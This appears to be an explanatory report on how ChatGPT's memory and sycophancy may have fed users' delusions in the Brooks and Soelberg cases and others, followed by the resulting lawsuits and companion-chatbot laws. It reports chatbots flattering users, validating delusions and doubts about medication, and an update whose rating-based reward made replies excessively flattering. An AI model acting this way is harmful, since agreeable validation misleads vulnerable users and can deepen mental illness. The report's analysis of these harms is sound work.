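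Both Milton and the lawyers point to the April 2025 update that let ChatGPT draw on past chats. But OpenAI first gave that feature only to paying subscribers, and Brooks started on a free account. Milton says Brooks upgraded about two days later, when he was already obsessed. The older saved memories feature might have contributed in those first days, but agreeable answers within a conversation seem enough to explain how the obsession began.

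Memory could have mattered more in the following weeks. GPT-4o's context window holds roughly 100,000 words at most, so it could not have contained the whole exchange. The theory must have persisted through recent messages, Brooks's retellings, stored information or some combination. The published excerpts don't show how much each contributed.

### How a stored belief could return as confirmation

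In a hypothetical example of the proposed feedback loop, a user suggests a new theory of numbers on Monday, and the assistant calls it promising. The system saves a note that the user has developed a new theory of numbers. On Thursday, he opens a new conversation and asks whether the theory could break encryption. The system inserts the note, and the model builds on the theory as though it were established. The user takes this for a second opinion and replies with more confidence, and the system saves another note that his theory breaks encryption.

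Quartz describes the same process, in which one agreeable answer can influence replies weeks later, even on another topic. The user mistakenly counts one opinion many times. Suppose he gives his theory a 1% chance of being right, and the assistant endorses 90% of correct theories and 80% of wrong ones. One endorsement should raise his estimate to about 1.1%. If he treats 50 endorsements as independent, he will reach 78%. But if the other 49 follow from the first, they add no evidence, and his estimate should stay at 1.1%.

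Tests on models support part of this account. They show that saved notes can preserve a user's mistake but leave out the assistant's correction, and that models often defer to those notes. It is much less certain whether real users then take the repeated mistake as independent support for what they believe.

A single long conversation can produce a similar loop, because earlier replies stay in the context window. OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long chats, and Adler recommends nudging people to start new ones. With memory on, though, stored notes may carry the old belief into a new chat. OpenAI could test this by asking a model questions like Brooks's in new conversations, with and without the stored notes.

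### Cases with a prior illness or other risks

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate filed a separate suit.

His estate's lawyers allege in Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* that ChatGPT accumulated his ideas through memory and kept validating them, first confirming his suspicions and later suggesting new ones. They also allege that when he asked for a clinical evaluation, ChatGPT rated his risk of delusion "near zero".

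The same lawyers say Soelberg's mental health began to decline in 2018 and describe unsafe alcohol use, so he was probably already vulnerable. CrimeOnline's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT Encouraged Man to Kill His Mother, Himself* (2025) adds that OpenAI had declined to give the conversations to Adams's estate. Without the full chats and the stored memories, outsiders can't separate the effect of memory from the effects of agreeable replies or his illness.

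The clinical report *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had never been psychotic before, but she was short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants. Her chat logs showed the chatbot encouraging the belief, which went away after hospital treatment with antipsychotic medication. It returned three months later, after she had stopped that medication, restarted the stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily. Because these factors were all present at once, it isn't possible to tell which of them caused the relapse.

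Milton describes two more Ontario men but does not attribute their beliefs to chatbot memory. Tom Millar, who already had post-traumatic stress disorder, was grateful for ChatGPT's help with a compensation claim. He later became convinced that he had found an equation linking his condition to quantum science. Joe Alary spent over $25,000 on computing equipment for a supposed grand unified theory. After a stay in a psychiatric ward, he refused mood stabilisers when his chatbot validated his doubts about them.

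### What the cases can establish

These cases are good evidence that conversations with a chatbot can lead to harm. In Brooks's chats, ChatGPT not only agreed with him but also named the theory, proposed uses for it and drafted the warnings. Brooks had no training in computer science and could hardly have written the code himself.

These cases can't show how common such harm is. Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported cases by late 2025, and a support group that Brooks helped found had more than 200 people by January 2026. People join such a group because something has gone wrong, and nobody knows how many similar cases go unreported.

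Some users would have become ill without a chatbot. At a plausible rough rate of 25 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, 500 million users would include 125,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. A few hundred reports can't show that chatbots raise the total.

Clinicians also disagree about how to interpret such cases. Pierre and colleagues note that it remains unclear to what extent chatbots induce new psychosis rather than worsen an existing problem. The illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use, because someone who is becoming manic may sleep little and talk to a chatbot all night. Psychiatric patients were already describing control by projectors and X-rays in the 1910s, so a delusion that features a new technology need not be caused by it.

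The Brooks case is harder to explain this way. He had no known history of mental illness, and he gave up the belief soon after Gemini contradicted it. Clinical delusions usually resist contrary evidence, so Brooks may have been closer to badly misinformed than psychotic. This makes it more plausible that the chatbot contributed to his belief, though the popular label "AI psychosis" fits his case less well.

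Lawsuits also leave out people who benefited. Brooks and Millar both found ChatGPT useful before it harmed them. Members of a Reddit group for people with AI partners held virtual funerals when OpenAI prepared to replace GPT-4o. Their grief suggests that they valued these relationships, though it doesn't prove that the relationships were good for them.

### The withdrawn update and later changes

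In late April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that users found excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's follow-up account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also reported that the company had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Companies rarely make statements on this question, but OpenAI gave no figures.

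Brooks asked about pi roughly a week after OpenAI promised to fix the problem, so the withdrawn version of GPT-4o can't explain what happened to him. The version that remained was evidently still agreeable enough for it to happen.

That summer OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had designed to be less sycophantic. The company later worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update mentioned earlier, and reported 65% to 80% fewer improper replies to people in distress. It also began encouraging users to take breaks during long sessions, and in September 2025 it introduced parental controls that can turn off memory for a teenager's account.

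The memory system OpenAI introduced in June 2026 may correct outdated notes, but that wouldn't necessarily interrupt the feedback loop. A process that revised notes by rereading Brooks's chats would have found plenty of support for his theory.

OpenAI responded to Brooks's suit by calling the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and saying it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that OpenAI responded to a later case by saying the version involved is no longer available. That may be reassuring about current risk, but it doesn't settle whether the old version caused harm.

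### What courts have decided

Most rulings so far concern procedure. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve ChatGPT cases, including Brooks's, for joint handling and paused them until a new judge took over. The lawyers who asked for the cases to be combined list "persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details" among the features that allegedly fostered dependency. Murphy did not rule on that allegation.

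On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the suit by Soelberg's estate while the suit over the death of Soelberg's mother went ahead in state court. According to the Daily Journal (2026), he doubted that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one. His decision did not address whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

In 2025, a federal court in Florida let a mother proceed with parts of her lawsuit against another company, Character Technologies, over its chatbot. According to a George Mason University (2026) presentation, the case means that courts may treat a chatbot as a product under liability law, rather than only as a service or a form of expression. AI Productivity reports that the company agreed in January 2026 to settle similar suits involving teenagers, and a settlement sets no precedent.

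Courts can also order companies to hand over evidence. In April 2026, a woman alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her former partner's delusions about her and helped him to harass her. A California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If plaintiffs in other cases obtain stored memories as well as chat logs, experts could check which memories the model was given before a harmful reply.

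Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The attorneys general mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and fosters dependency.

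### Laws on companions and manipulation

Laws in New York, California and the EU address parts of the problem, but none of the provisions below limits what a chatbot may remember about an adult.

| Law | Memory | Disclosure | Emotional influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Retaining information from earlier sessions is part of the definition of a companion | A notice that the companion is not human, when use begins and every three hours | Operators need a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services |
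| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship across conversations | A notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human; reminders every three hours for known minors, including to take a break | Operators need a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm |
| EU AI Act, with the manipulation ban in force since February 2025 | No specific limit in the ban | Since August 2026, users must know they are dealing with an AI | Bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities where significant harm results or is likely |

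New York's law comes closest to treating memory as a source of emotional influence. But it exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for productivity, research or technical help, so OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't cover ChatGPT.

The required notices would probably not have helped Brooks much, because he knew all along that he was talking to an AI. Experiments also suggest that an AI label barely reduces persuasion. A notice that a reply drew on his earlier chats might have helped more, because it would have warned him that he wasn't getting a fresh opinion by starting a new conversation.

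No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws has changed users' beliefs, attachment or safety. From July 2027, California will require companies to report how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could mean more users were in distress or the software had become better at detecting it.
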